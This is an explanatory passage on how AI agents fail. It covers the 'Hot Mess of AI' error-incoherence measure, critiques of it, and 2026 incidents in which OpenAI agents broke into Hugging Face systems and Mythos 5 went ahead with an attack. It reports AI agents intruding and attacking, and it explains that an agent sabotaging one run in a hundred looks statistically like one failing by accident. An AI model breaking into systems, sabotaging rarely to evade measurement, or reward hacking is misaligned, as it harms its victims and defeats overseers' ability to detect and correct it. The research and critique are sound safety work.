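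Developers could predict a specific new failure only if they knew how a model would apply what it learned in training to unfamiliar situations. Pachocki says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of this and are unlikely to develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI. He gives the example of the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into computer systems but kept to a rule against manipulating people. Their training was supposed to teach them both kinds of restraint, and OpenAI could not have used any existing theory to predict which one would fail.

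### Are failures systematic or random?

Even someone who can't name the next failure might be able to predict whether it will look like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal or like an accident. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by giving models the same task many times. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its error is systematic. If its answers vary, part of the error is random. In statistical terms,

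error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the systematic part and variance the random part. The researchers call variance divided by total error the model's *error-incoherence*. It ranges from 0, when all the error is systematic, to 1, when all of it is random.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included difficult science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, and the models usually attempted each one at least 30 times. On every task, errors were more random when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models might reason longer because a question is hard, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more random.

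The effect of model size was less consistent. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less random on easy questions and, if anything, slightly more random on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both random and systematic error fell as these models grew, but systematic error fell faster, so the models seemed to learn to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

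Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. Their accompanying blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, an AI that fails on a long task will more often be acting incoherently than following a clever, strange plan. Running the task several times and combining the results would then help, as it did in their experiments, but this isn't possible when the task has effects that can't be undone.

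This conclusion does not cover most reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks whose scores were close to what people wanted, and they expect that with a badly specified reward, the systematic part of the error would come to dominate as models improve. The boat in CoastRunners, which kept circling the same lagoon, is a simple example of systematic error. They also say that their results make reward hacking a relatively more important problem.

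### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM objected that error-incoherence is a ratio and does not measure how much error there is. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and its variance falls from 0.10 to 0.06, its error-incoherence triples from 25 to 75 per cent, even though its answers vary less and are on average much closer to the right one. RobertM also pointed out that a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. Bias can therefore come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal.

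The ratio is especially misleading for rare failures. If an agent passes a software test with probability *q*, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, its total error is 1 − *q*, its squared bias is (1 − *q*)² and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so its error-incoherence is *q*. An agent that deliberately sabotages one run in 100 therefore has an error-incoherence of 99 per cent, the same as an agent that fails one run in 100 by accident. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, replied to RobertM that a deceptive AI would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve an outcome people did not want. That is true of an AI that misbehaves every time, but not of one that waits for a rare opportunity.

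*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers another possible explanation for the link between longer reasoning and more varied answers. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a longer one can make several seem plausible. The link would then come from the questions and appear whatever model was answering them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The correlation would still help forecast behaviour on similar questions, but it would be weaker evidence about how AI agents fail in general.

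*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that an agent may forget something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or choose badly despite having all the relevant information. The essay predicts that forgetting causes most of the randomness in long tasks, and proposes testing this by repeating the important information just before the agent acts. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar when it replayed Mythos 5's attack. It added facts about the victim just beforehand, but the model still went ahead. Forgetting those facts therefore can't explain that failure, though forgetting may explain others.

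In the discussion of RobertM's post, Sohl-Dickstein accepted some of the criticism. He apologised for the blog post, which he said had been written hastily, and the revised version describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. He still said the link between longer tasks and more random errors was extremely robust, and argued that measured trends are a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments are.

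The 2026 incidents suggest that a long task can also end in a consistent failure. Mythos 5 had been working for a long time when it was about to attack, and its behaviour from that point was far from random. But the replays started from a record of what the model had already done, so they don't show how often a fresh run would have reached the same point. To find out, researchers would have to run the whole task many times from the beginning and measure how often the agent goes wrong and how similar its failures are.
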